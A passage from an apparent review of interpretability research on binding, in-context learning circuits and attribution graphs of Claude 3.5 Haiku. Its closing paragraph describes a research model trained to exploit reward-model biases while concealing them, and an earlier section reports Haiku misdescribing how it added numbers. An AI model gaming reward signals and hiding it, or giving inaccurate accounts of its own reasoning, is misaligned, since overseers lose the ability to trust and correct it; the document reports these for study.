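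They also edited the tags directly. They estimated the difference between tag 1 and tag 0 by averaging over 500 prompts, then added it to the first country's activation and subtracted it from the second's. This should swap the countries' partners without changing the countries themselves. The table shows how often the model still gave the original answer.

| Change | Question about first person | Question about second person |
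|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the people's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |

Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The tags also transferred between tasks. With three pairs, tags estimated from questions about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy on the capitals task, compared with 88% for the task's own tags and 33% for guessing.

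Every sufficiently large model in the LLaMA and Pythia families used binding IDs, and the edits worked better in larger models. Feng and Steinhardt see this as a counterexample to the idea that larger models are harder to interpret. The counterexample is fair for this variable, although their tests used only two or three pairs.

Feng and Steinhardt also found a task where the account fails. They gave Tulu-13b, a model trained to follow instructions, two labelled options, such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", and then a film review to classify. They copied in activations from a prompt with the labels reversed, but only at the end of each option's line, where the text was identical in both prompts. This almost completely reversed the model's answers. If those activations had contained only the option and a tag, the answers should not have changed. The model must have stored the label itself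 there, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding.

### A circuit for tracking boxes

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, looked for the components that bind objects to boxes. They gave Llama-7B lists of what seven boxes contained, with entries such as "The apple is in box F, the computer is in box Q", followed by "Box F contains the". Using path patching, they found a circuit of 72 attention heads, counting a head separately at each token position where it acts.

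| Group | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | 5 | Attend to words near the box's first mention |
| Position detectors | 20 | Work out the item's position in the list |
| Position transmitters | 7 | Bring that position to the final token |
| Value fetchers | 40 | Attend to the item and copy it |

On its own, the circuit answered 66% of prompts correctly, the same as the full model, while guessing among the seven items would give 14%. Its faithfulness was therefore 100%, in a model more than 50 times the size of GPT-2 small. But this score compares only overall accuracy, and the test left every MLP running. When the researchers removed the position transmitters, accuracy fell to 2% in the circuit but only to 23% in the full model, so other components evidently do some of the same work.

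To check that the middle two groups carry a position, Prakash and colleagues copied the groups' outputs from a second prompt, with different items and boxes, into the model's run on the original prompt. If the second prompt asked about the third box, the model should name the third item in the original list. For the position transmitters, this happened in 34% to 38% of cases when the second prompt contained irrelevant text or altered punctuation, but in only 16% when one clause put the box before the item. The researchers concluded that the heads carry more than a simple position, but could not say exactly what. They also could not establish what the structure readers contribute.

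The study's main purpose was to compare Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions. The same 72 heads recovered 97% of the accuracy of Vicuna-7B, which was trained on user conversations. They recovered 89% for Goat-7B and 88% for FLoat-7B, which were both trained on arithmetic. Both arithmetic versions tracked boxes with 82% accuracy, better than the original. Their own circuits had 175 heads, including 54 of the original 72.

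Copying the value fetchers' outputs from either arithmetic-trained version into Llama-7B raised its accuracy to that version's level. The extra training therefore seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism rather than replaced it. Goat's larger circuit also worked in the original Llama-7B, where it scored 77%, compared with 66% for the full model. The IOI circuit similarly outperforms its full model on prompts with extra Marys.

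### Longer lists need more than position

A list of two pairs has no middle, which turns out to be important. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested lists of up to 20 groups in nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and found that the models combine three ways of retrieving an answer.

Suppose the original prompt is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", followed by a question about what Tim loves. In a second prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. The researchers copied the residual stream at the final token from the second prompt into the first, just before the layers where the model retrieves the answer. Each mechanism predicts a different result:

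| Mechanism | What the copied activation refers to | Answer in the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | Jam |
| Lexical | The pair containing Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie" | Pie |

The reflexive mechanism is useful because attention can only look backwards. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model would ideally have stored "tea" alongside "Tim", but it processes "Tim" before "tea". It can instead store a pointer to "Tim" at the later word "tea". When the question mentions tea, the model can find that pointer and follow it back to "Tim".

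The copied activation could also have contained the answer "pie", which would give the same result. To rule this out, the researchers changed the answer in the second prompt to "cod", a word absent from the original prompt. If the activation had contained the answer, the model would have answered "cod", but it did not. It did answer "cod" when they copied the activation from one layer later, after retrieval.

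In Gemma-2-2b, position almost alone determined the answer for the first and last of 20 groups, but in only about 20% of cases for the middle groups. There the positional signal was blurred across neighbouring groups, and the other two mechanisms helped to identify the right group. The lexical mechanism mattered most when the answer came last in its group, and the reflexive one when it came first. In both the box prompts of Prakash and colleagues and the entity-binding prompts of Rai and colleagues, the answer is an item that comes before its box, so a purely positional account of those tasks is probably incomplete.

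Gur-Arieh and colleagues turned their account into a formula for the score of group i:

score(i) = w · N(i; p, σ²) + a (if i is the lexical group) + b (if i is the reflexive group)

Here N is a bell curve centred on the position p that the positional mechanism selects. Its width σ depends on p and is larger in the middle of the list than at the ends. The sizes of a and b also depend on which groups the two mechanisms select. With these quantities fitted to data, the formula's predictions scored 0.95 against Gemma-2-2b's output on held-out combinations of positions, where 1 is a perfect match. Position alone scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 for treating all 20 groups as equally likely.

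The 0.95 is impressive, but the formula predicted only the relative probabilities of the listed answers, averaged over 150 interventions. So it could be less accurate on single prompts, and it doesn't explain why the model chooses an answer from the list at all.

The pattern held across all nine models on two tasks, across ten tasks in two of the models, and under varied wording. Adding about 10,000 tokens of filler sentences between the groups weakened the lexical mechanism and almost eliminated the positional signal in the first half of the list, except in the first group. The paper suggests that this may explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long inputs.

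Later work supports the finding about position but suggests that the mixture depends on training. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) also found that, in Gemma-2-2b, position works well at the ends of the list and poorly in the middle. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) used text prompts with up to eight objects to compare models trained only on text with models also trained on images. The text-only models relied on position, while the models also trained on images mainly matched the content of the words.

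### Lookbacks in stories about beliefs

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied a task that requires binding. In each story, two characters take turns filling containers with drinks. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Llama-3-70B-Instruct then has to answer a question about what one of them believes a container holds. If Bob can't see what Carla does, the right answer about what he believes is in her cup is "unknown".

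The researchers argue that the model numbers the characters, containers and drinks by order of appearance, then uses a process they call a lookback. The model makes two copies of the same reference. It places one, the address, next to information that may be useful later, and the other, the pointer, at a later token. When an attention head matches the pointer to the address, it copies the information to the later token.

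To answer a question about Carla's cup, the model needs two lookbacks. The first uses "second character" and "second container" to retrieve "second drink", and the next uses "second drink" to retrieve "coffee".

The best evidence for the intermediate step comes from an intervention that produces an answer correct for neither story. In the original story, the first drink is beer and the second is coffee, and the correct answer is "coffee". Another story reverses the order of the characters and containers and uses new drinks, so its correct answer is "tea", the first drink. The researchers copied the final token's activation from that story into the original. If the activation already contained the answer, the model should output "tea". If it contained only "first drink", the model should retrieve the first drink from the original story and output "beer". Copying at layers 34 to 52 consistently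 produced "beer", and copying after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 cases.

When a story states that Bob can see what Carla does, a third lookback seems to give Bob access to information about her. Copying activations from the sentence that states this changed the model's answer from "unknown" at layers 10 to 23. Copying them from the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. Between those ranges, only copying both worked. One would expect this if the model were matching an address in one place to a pointer in the other, since changing only one would break the match. The retrieved information may be Carla's number in the order of characters, but stories with only two characters can't settle this.

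Prakash and colleagues describe the result as an end-to-end mechanism, and it connects more steps than most accounts of models this large. But they used only stories that the model answered correctly, so the mechanism has not been tested on the model's errors. Each story also has just two characters and two containers. Given what happens to position in longer lists, the model would probably need more than ordering numbers to keep track of a story with 20 characters.

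### Multiple choice in Chinchilla

Answering a multiple-choice question also involves binding, because the model has to connect the text of the right answer to its letter. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) using Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model. They needed a large model because the smaller versions could not do the task. On MMLU questions, the 7-billion-parameter version chose the right letter 26% of the time, about as often as guessing, while the largest version scored 68%. The smaller versions failed even when the question only asked which option contained a given word.

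The researchers chose six subjects in which Chinchilla does well and did not study how it knows the answer. They measured how much each component directly raised the right letter's logit relative to the average logit of all four letters. Of more than 5,000 attention heads and MLPs, 32 heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80% of the positive contributions. Copying the outputs of all 45 from a question with a different answer recovered most of the model's performance on that question.

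The 45 components do not necessarily perform most of the computation, because they act near its end and their outputs already reflect the results of earlier components. The known earlier components include "content gatherer" heads, which attend to the end of the right answer's text and pass information to the final token. "Correct letter" heads then use this information to attend to the right letter and copy it. How the content gatherers come to attend to the right answer is still unknown.

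Lieberum and colleagues then investigated what the correct letter heads represent. They could reduce the vectors that these heads compare to three dimensions without affecting performance, and in one prominent head the four letters formed the corners of a tetrahedron. They guessed that the dimensions represented "Nth item in a list", in which case the heads should work with other labels too.

- Changing the punctuation between the options, or removing the introduction to the question, made little difference.
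- With random capital letters such as O, E, B and P, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance.
- With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did poorly, and the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing.

The vectors for the new labels pointed in roughly the same directions as before but were shorter. The heads therefore seem to use both list position and something specific to A, B, C and D. The researchers wrote a short program to describe the heads, but warned that its variable names were only approximately right. They also didn't know why almost all of the 45 components lowered B's score when B was the right answer, once their indirect effects were included.

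Researchers have since partly traced multiple-choice answering in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and have studied how smaller models retrieve labels from examples in the prompt.

### From variables to weights

In both binding and multiple choice, a simple variable explained model behavior well on the first set of inputs but only partly on later ones. The results on longer lists give some reason to think that researchers will not keep finding new mechanisms as they try more varied prompts, because the same three appeared in three model families and across ten tasks. Few circuits found in small models have been tested on such a wide range of models and tasks.

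The larger gap is in explaining how the model's weights compute these variables. Feng and Steinhardt explicitly studied how activations store bindings, not how the model constructs them. The box circuit consists of specific attention heads and leaves out the MLPs. The belief-tracking study locates its variables at particular tokens and ranges of layers, and the numbers in the formula for longer lists were fitted to the model's outputs, not derived from its weights.

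*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) comes closer to the computation by examining the vectors that attention heads compare, using 3,000 prompts with nine item-box pairs each. Contrasting the box in the matching position with the other boxes isolates the dimensions that heads use to match by order, and a similar contrast isolates those they use to match by the item's identity. This helps explain how a head finds the right box once the relevant information is in place, but not how earlier layers count the pairs and write each pair's number into the residual stream.

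## A circuit for in-context learning in models of three to four billion parameters

Most studies of binding explain how a model retrieves a pairing better than how it stored one. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Andrew Gao and William Gao, November 2026) explains both storage and retrieval for a related ability, few-shot in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. The paper traces one such task through three open models, each roughly 25 to 30 times the size of GPT-2 small. Its account is the hardest so far to reconcile with the claim that complete mechanisms exist only in small models.

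Each main prompt has twelve labelled sentences, six from each of two classes, followed by one unlabelled sentence. Complaints might get the label "bar" and compliments "foo", as in "My train was late again -> bar". If the last line is "The hotel lost our bags ->", the model should output "bar". Because the labels are arbitrary, the model can't have memorised the answer.

Cho, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, had already outlined a process in which the model encodes each example and merges the encoding with the example's label token, where later heads can read it. Gao and Gao tried to identify which heads perform each step and what triggers the reading. They worked mainly on Qwen3-4B, an Alibaba model with 36 layers of 32 attention heads, and repeated many of the tests on SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B.

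They score the model by its margin, which for one-token labels equals the logit difference. A margin of 2 nats means the right label is about seven times as likely as the wrong one.

### From the examples to the answer

| Group in Qwen3-4B | Layers | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads (16) | 1–9 | Labels | Signal that a label has appeared before |
| Writers (about 20) | 10–23 | Labels | Record the class of the sentence before the label |
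| Pooling heads | 20–23 | Final arrow | Collect the repeat signals |
| Query heads (2) | 22–23 | Final arrow | Record the class of the new sentence |
| Readers (about 90) | Mostly 21–29 | Final arrow | Attend to labels of the matching class and copy them |
| Brakes (24) | 22–34 | Final arrow | Lower the score of the most recent label |
| Copiers | 30–35 | Final arrow | Turn what the readers collected into logits |

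At each "bar" in the example, the writers attend back to the words of the complaint and add a vector representing its class. The residual stream at "bar" then holds both the label and the class of the sentence before it. At the final arrow, the query heads record that the new sentence is a complaint. The readers compare this with what the writers stored, attend most to the labels that followed complaints, and copy "bar". The readers work much like induction heads, but match a class of sentence instead of a repeated word.

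Each position's key helps determine where a head attends, and its value is what the head copies. If the account is right, the class should act through the keys and the label through the values. Gao and Gao tested this by copying keys or values from an altered prompt into the eight readers with the sharpest attention. The table shows changes in the margin, in nats.

| Change to the prompt | Whole change | Readers' keys only | Readers' values only |
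|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange the two labels throughout | −7.18 | +0.56 | −2.16 |
| Replace one example with a sentence of the other class | −2.87 | −0.55 | +0.10 |

These eight heads account for only part of either effect, but that part is on the predicted side. Replacing an example with another sentence of the same class changed the margin by only 0.08, so the readers seem to respond to the class rather than the particular sentence.

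### The gate and the brakes

Most text contains no labelled examples, so a model that copied a label after every arrow would usually be wrong. Gao and Gao found that the readers work properly only when some label has appeared twice in the prompt. The model gave the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60–80% with two, and 96% with six.

The gate works through the attention sink. A head's attention shares have to add up to 1, so a head with nothing to read must still attend somewhere, and these heads use the first token of the prompt. The share that a reader gives to matching labels is

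n·eᴸ / (n·eᴸ + (N − n) + r + eˢ)

where n of the N labels match, L and S are the head's attention scores for a matching label and for the sink, and r covers all the other tokens. Labels that don't match have a score of zero. Suppose that six of twelve labels match, eᴸ is 4, and r + eˢ is 10. The matching labels get 24/40 of the attention, or 60%. If a higher S raises r + eˢ to 90, they get 24/120, or 20%. The repeat signal mainly lowers S relative to L, which frees attention for the labels.

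Gao and Gao fitted the constants for each head on prompts with twelve examples. The formula came within 0.1 of the measured share for 127 of the 140 heads in Qwen3-4B that attend noticeably to labels. It also did well on prompts with one label per class (median error 0.07), but it failed on prompts with eighteen examples, where the median error was 0.15 and it overestimated the share for more than 90% of heads. Each head gives a roughly fixed amount of attention to all the matching labels together, whereas the formula implies that extra matching labels attract extra attention. One reader head gave 18% of its attention to six matching labels and 19% to nine. Gao and Gao can't yet explain why the amount stays roughly fixed.

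The gate is only partly explained. Removing the sixteen duplicate-token heads moved the repeat signal only about halfway to its level in prompts without repeated labels, and the source of the other half is unknown. When the researchers added the signal back, only a quarter to a third of its effect on the answer passed through the attention of the twenty main readers. In SmolLM3 and Llama, removing the duplicate-token heads shifted the signal in the expected direction, but the answers did not change as the account predicts.

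The brakes resemble the negative name movers in the IOI circuit. Removing all 24 brakes nearly tripled the average margin in Qwen3-4B but also left the model biased towards whichever label came last. The readers attend more to recent labels, and the brakes offset this.

These names describe what the heads do on one kind of prompt. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) warns that a head's behaviour across ordinary text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. It cites earlier work showing that one of the inhibition heads in the IOI circuit suppresses copying much more generally.

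### Why there are so many readers

Removing twenty readers at once lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while removing twenty random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. No single reader is necessary, since removing the most important one lowered the margin by only 0.09 nats.

Gao and Gao attribute this to the weak output of each head. No head in Qwen3-4B directly added more than 0.2 nats to the answer, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. In practice the model uses many more. When the new sentence changed class, 14 heads accounted for half of the direct change in the answer, and 46 accounted for 80%.

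One of their experiments shows that this can't be the whole explanation. If the readers were numerous only because each is weak, a few amplified readers should be able to replace the others. With one pair of labels, removing seventeen of the twenty main readers worsened performance by 0.89 nats. Multiplying the output of the remaining three by four reduced that deficit only to 0.46 nats, and multiplying it by eight made performance worse. The seventeen evidently supply information that the other three lack. The limit of 0.2 nats also describes what this model learned, and nothing in the architecture requires it.

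Earlier work gives induction-like heads a smaller role. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact encoding of the task, in 12 language models. They found that few-shot learning depends mainly on function-vector heads, especially in larger models. The disagreement may be partly about labels, because Gao and Gao regard the output of their two query heads as the same kind of object as a function vector, and the readers use that output to find a match.

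### Labels that already mean something

The circuit is less tidy when the labels are real words, because the model can answer from the examples or from what the words mean. If sentences about animals are labeled "animal" and sentences about food are labeled "food", both sources give the same answer. Swapping the two labels makes the two sources conflict. Qwen3-4B favored the label that matched the examples by 5.40 nats with the natural labels and by 0.35 nats with the swapped ones. Half the sum of these margins, 2.87 nats, is the effect of the examples, and half the difference, 2.52 nats, is the effect of the words' meaning.

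The heads identified so far kept only about a quarter of the part that follows the examples. Gao and Gao then removed other heads one at a time on prompts with word labels and found 110 more that mattered. Many of these heads also attend to the right labels on other prompts, but they make little difference when the label is an invented word. With these heads added, the circuit came within 0.16 nats of the full model's 2.87.

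The part that follows the words' meaning mostly lies outside the circuit and seems to depend heavily on MLPs. Removing the MLPs outside the last layers worsened performance by 3.8 nats with natural labels, compared with 1.1 with symbol labels such as "foo" and "bar".

### Keeping only the named heads

Gao and Gao tested the circuit as a whole by keeping the named heads and replacing every other head's output at the final arrow with that head's output on another prompt. The resulting margins for Qwen3-4B, in nats, were as follows.

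| Heads kept | Symbol labels (such as foo, bar) | Rare-word labels (such as zorp, quil) |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,152 | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| First set of 79 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Final set of 189 | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| Random set | −0.09 | 0.16 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |

Gao and Gao summarise the result for the 79 heads as about 60% of the margin, but the figures in the table give 49% and 59%. Using average activations instead of those from another prompt gives 60% and 77%. The 189 heads are the 79 plus the 110 from the word-label prompts, so the test with invented labels is a fairly independent check on most of them. Random sets of the same size, drawn from the same layers, retained almost none of the margin.

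The choice of replacement matters as much here as it does for IOI. When the researchers used averages over ordinary text, the named heads did no better than a random set. In an early version of the other-prompt test, the replacement came from a prompt with the same sentences but a different pair of invented labels, so it still contained the right mapping from class to label. With symbol labels, the 79 heads were 0.49 nats above the full model in that version and 0.28 nats below it in the corrected test.

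### A circuit that beats its model

The 189 heads alone produce more than twice the full model's margin, which Gao and Gao treat as evidence for the circuit. They argue that the circuit is complete in the layers where the mechanism operates, because removing the remaining heads in those layers no longer hurts performance.

The heads left out of the circuit still affect the margin, and on balance they lower it further. Removing those in layers 20 to 27 raised it by 0.40 nats with symbol labels and 0.99 with rare words, and removing those in layers 28 to 35 raised it by another 0.35 and 0.65. The circuit therefore contains all the heads needed to get the right answer, but not all the heads that determine how strongly the full model prefers it.

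Wang and colleagues' definition of faithfulness counts an overshoot as a gap too, so the larger set is less faithful. Its margin differs from the model's by 0.89 and 1.26 nats, compared with 0.28 and 0.47 for the set of 79. The search of the middle layers probably contributed to the overshoot, because it added heads whose removal lowered the margin, and a circuit that gains mostly helpful heads will tend to have a larger margin than the model it came from.

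The overshoot could also hide errors. If the components left out of the circuit suppress the correct label enough to make the full model sometimes choose the wrong one, the circuit will get those prompts right, as the IOI circuit does with most of GPT-2 small's mistakes. The published scores are averages over prompts, so they don't measure how often this happens. The overshoot doesn't appear in every case. In Llama-3.2-3B, the final circuit of 163 heads came within 0.03 nats of the full model with symbol labels but exceeded it by 0.75 nats with rare words.

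### Other sizes and home-made versions

Gao and Gao searched for the same parts in four sizes of Qwen3. They removed the heads in the upper layers one at a time and counted a head as a reader if removing it reliably lowered the margin.

| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads tested | 288 | 288 | 640 | 640 |
| Readers | 70 | 48 | 89 | 103 |
| Largest reader, as share of the margin | 22% | 18% | 18% | 15% |
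| Margin with exchanged word labels (nats) | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 1.05 |

They conclude that larger models spread the reading over more heads. The falling share of the largest reader supports this, but the number of readers is less clear evidence. The model with 1.7 billion parameters had fewer readers than the one with 0.6 billion, and the two larger models had more than twice as many heads to test. Readers made up the largest share of tested heads in the smallest model.

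The last row bears on a behavioural finding by Wei and colleagues in 2023 that only large models follow the examples when meaningful labels are swapped. Gao and Gao found readers, brakes and a working gate even at 0.6 billion parameters. Models of different sizes differed in how strongly the readers outweighed the words' meaning and how strongly some brakes suppressed it. Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit* reports something similar for the number of examples rather than model size. In three model families, a circuit for applying abstract rules was already working before the models became accurate, and the effect of individual heads grew up to eightfold between one example and ten.

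The 189 heads also worked in the version of Qwen3-4B that Alibaba trained to follow instructions. With invented labels, they matched or exceeded that model's margin. With word labels, they kept 79% of the part of the margin that follows the examples. This is useful evidence because nearly all production models have had this kind of training.

Gao and Gao also built the mechanism by setting the weights of a three-layer transformer by hand, and it reproduced the attention formula and the gate. This shows that the proposed parts are enough to perform the task, but not that a trained model uses them. They therefore trained a transformer with 3.4 million parameters on an artificial version of the task. It developed one or two readers and label positions that store classes, but no gate.

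They reasoned that the small model didn't need a gate because reading the labels always helped in its training data. When they changed the data so that reading helped only when a label had repeated, four of five training runs learned the task, and all four developed a gate. They proposed the explanation after seeing the first result, but they then tested it with the new training runs. Artificially switching the gate worked only partly, and its effect varied between runs.

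### Compared with IOI and the working standard

The final circuit uses 189 of Qwen3-4B's 1,152 heads (16%), and the IOI circuit uses 26 of 144 (18%). The shares are similar, but the two papers tested their circuits differently. Wang and colleagues removed every combination of head and token position outside their circuit, which includes only 1.1% of these combinations. Gao and Gao removed heads only at the final arrow, so everything at the examples, including the writers, ran as normal. Their test of the whole circuit therefore covers how the model reads the stored labels, while the evidence for how it stores them comes from the separate experiments on keys and values.

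The account clearly meets the first condition for a complete mechanism, because it covers two classes, short sentences, at most twelve examples, and mostly one-token labels. It also largely meets the fourth condition, because the researchers confirmed their main groups of heads on newly drawn prompts, although the attention formula fails on longer prompts.

It does not meet the second condition. Gao and Gao's circuit takes the recognition of a complaint as an input, so their account starts partway through the computation. They tested all 640 heads in the first twenty layers at the final arrow, and 636 changed the margin by no more than 0.02 nats each. Together these heads contribute something, but nobody knows what any of them does. The circuit also leaves the late MLPs running without explaining what they compute, although between 30% and 40% of what the main readers contribute in Qwen3-4B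 reaches the answer through them.

The account does better than most on the third condition, predicting failures. It explains why models often fail when no label repeats, and it suggests which classes a model can't learn from examples. For example, Qwen3-4B never learned to label words by their third letter, and the researchers found no simple representation of such classes for the writers to store. When the researchers wrote the class into the label positions and the query by hand, accuracy on these prompts rose from 50% to 71%. But these results concern types of task, and the account has not been tested on the individual prompts that the model gets wrong.

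The heads' roles may also carry over to other prompts less well than the diagram suggests. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied attention heads in three models with seven to eight billion parameters. Removing the heads damaged the behaviour and restoring them repaired it, but copying their activations into another prompt did not cleanly transfer the computation. Those tests used other tasks and models, so they don't contradict Gao and Gao, who took the idea of same-answer controls from Quirke. But the tests show why evidence from nearly identical prompts is limited.

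No other group appears to have published a replication or critique by early December 2026. On the published evidence, the account falls short of a complete mechanism for much the same reasons as the IOI circuit. For a task this simple, researchers reached a similar level of explanation despite a roughly 30-fold increase in model size, although the larger circuit has about seven times as many heads, most of which can be described only as groups.

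## What attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku establish

The circuits for indirect object identification and in-context learning explain much of what attention heads do but leave the MLPs unexplained. In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers that take roughly the opposite approach, breaking the MLPs' work down into readable features and taking the attention patterns as given. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method and evaluates it mostly on a small 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

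### From a prompt to a graph

A transcoder is a network that learns to imitate an MLP. It reads the same input and predicts the same output, but only a few of its many units are active at a time, which makes each unit easier to interpret. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) had already used transcoders to trace circuits, including the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small. Anthropic's researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each unit, or feature, reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

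aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ)

ŷₗ = D₁→ₗa₁ + D₂→ₗa₂ + … + Dₗ→ₗaₗ

Here xₗ is the residual stream at layer l, aₗ is the list of feature activations, and ŷₗ is the approximation of that layer's MLP output. E and D are learned matrices, and JumpReLU sets any activation below a threshold to zero. Training reduces the difference between ŷₗ and the real output while penalising active features. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token, and its reconstruction error is 21.7%.

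To explain one answer to one prompt, the researchers go through seven steps:

1. They substitute the transcoder's features for the MLPs, which gives a replacement model.
2. They freeze the attention patterns at the values they had when Haiku itself processed the prompt. They also freeze the model's normalisation steps, which rescale the residual stream. One feature's direct effect on another is then linear.
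3. They add error nodes, which hold whatever the features failed to reproduce at each layer and token position. With these, the replacement model's output on this prompt matches Haiku's exactly. Error nodes influence other nodes, but nothing in the graph explains where their own values come from.
4. They compute how strongly each feature influences later features and the answer.
5. They prune the graph to the nodes and connections with the most influence on the answer. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and 20% of the explained behaviour.
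6. They label the remaining features by hand, mainly from texts that activate them, and merge those with similar roles into groups.
7. They suppress or activate these groups in Haiku itself and compare the results with the graph.

In the fourth step, the direct influence of one feature on another is the first feature's activation times a fixed weight. To calculate indirect influence, the researchers ignore the signs of the connections, rescale each node's incoming connections to add up to 1, and sum over paths of every length. If "Dallas" features supply 80% of the input to "Texas" features, and "Texas" features supply 50% of the input to the answer, the influence of "Dallas" on the answer through that path is 40%.

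The grouping in the sixth step is necessary partly because the features are often too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Someone therefore has to decide that several different features belong together as "say 'during'".

### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Its attribution graph contains two routes to this answer, one that goes through Texas and one that uses a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. On the first route, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while the word "capital" activates "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capitals. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features then raise the score of "Austin", both directly and through "say Austin" features. The second route consists of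 direct positive connections from "Dallas" to "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues tested the longer route by changing groups of features in Haiku:

| Change | Effect on other features | Haiku's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" weaken; "say a capital" barely changes | Other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "say a capital" and "say Austin" weaken; "Texas" barely changes | – |
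| Suppress "say a capital" | – | Words that aren't capitals |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | – | Sacramento |

For the last test, the researchers took the "California" features from the graph of a second prompt, which mentioned Oakland instead of Dallas. They then suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones. Haiku answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that later parts of the model use these features to identify the state whose capital they should output. A model that relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not be expected to change its answer in this way.

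The swap doesn't measure how much the two-step route normally contributes to the answer. Strong enough changes to the "Texas" and "California" features could overwhelm the shortcut even if it normally contributes a lot. Some other swaps, in which the replacement was not a US state, needed stronger activations to change the answer.

The graph also leaves the lookup unexplained. The step from "Dallas" to "Texas" is an arrow between two groups of features, and Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have studied single steps of recall in more depth. Those researchers haven't explained the lookup either. Ameisen and colleagues traced "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" in the 18-layer model and found the additive pattern that Chughtai and colleagues had reported in Pythia, with one path promoting sports in general and another promoting basketball. But they say a complex set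 of mechanisms brings information about Jordan to his name, and they put the features involved into one mixed group.

The Dallas graph also contains a puzzling late feature that lowers the score of "Austin" when "Austin" is the likely answer. Lindsey and colleagues often see such features and are unsure of their exact role, but suspect that they regulate the model's confidence. Wang and colleagues suggested much the same for the negative name movers in GPT-2 small.

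### Adding 36 and 59

The researchers could describe features most precisely for addition, because they could plot each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For 36 + 59, one route in Haiku works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Other routes estimate the total, for example as near 92. Together, the routes give 95. When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one, which doesn't match the graph.

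The step that combines 6 and 9 acts like an entry in a memorised addition table. A transcoder feature can't recognise sums in general in a single step, because it adds separate contributions from each digit. If it responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. Some intermediate step therefore has to handle particular pairs of digits.

Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer to 98, as if Haiku had added 9 to 9 while keeping its estimate of the total. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the answer was 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such results.

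The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in text that contains no explicit sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps Haiku predict the year 1995, apparently by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. Replacing this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. This is unusually good evidence that a mechanism applies beyond the prompt where it was found, although Lindsey and colleagues do not establish how a citation triggers addition in Haiku.

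### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues asked for a rhyming couplet and gave Haiku the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku had begun the second line. The researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme when it reached the end of the line.

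Suppressing the "rabbit" features at that point made Haiku end the line with "habit". It also changed the words leading up to it, because the "rabbit" features had been promoting a comparison starting with "like a". The same changes at other tokens had no effect on the last word. The researchers then activated features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and Haiku ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. In one poem, it ended a line with "green" even though the previous line ended in "fall", so the activated features could override the rhyme.

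These experiments show that the features can determine how a line ends, but they provide less evidence about how often Haiku plans. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the other half, either the transcoder lacked the relevant features or Haiku didn't plan.

### A hidden goal and a hallucination

Lindsey and colleagues also studied a model that Marks and colleagues had given a hidden goal. Its training data included invented documents about the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues then trained it to exploit some of these biases and penalized it for mentioning them. The model also came to exploit biases that were only described in the documents, such as a supposed preference for poems that end with an extra verse about the poem itself.

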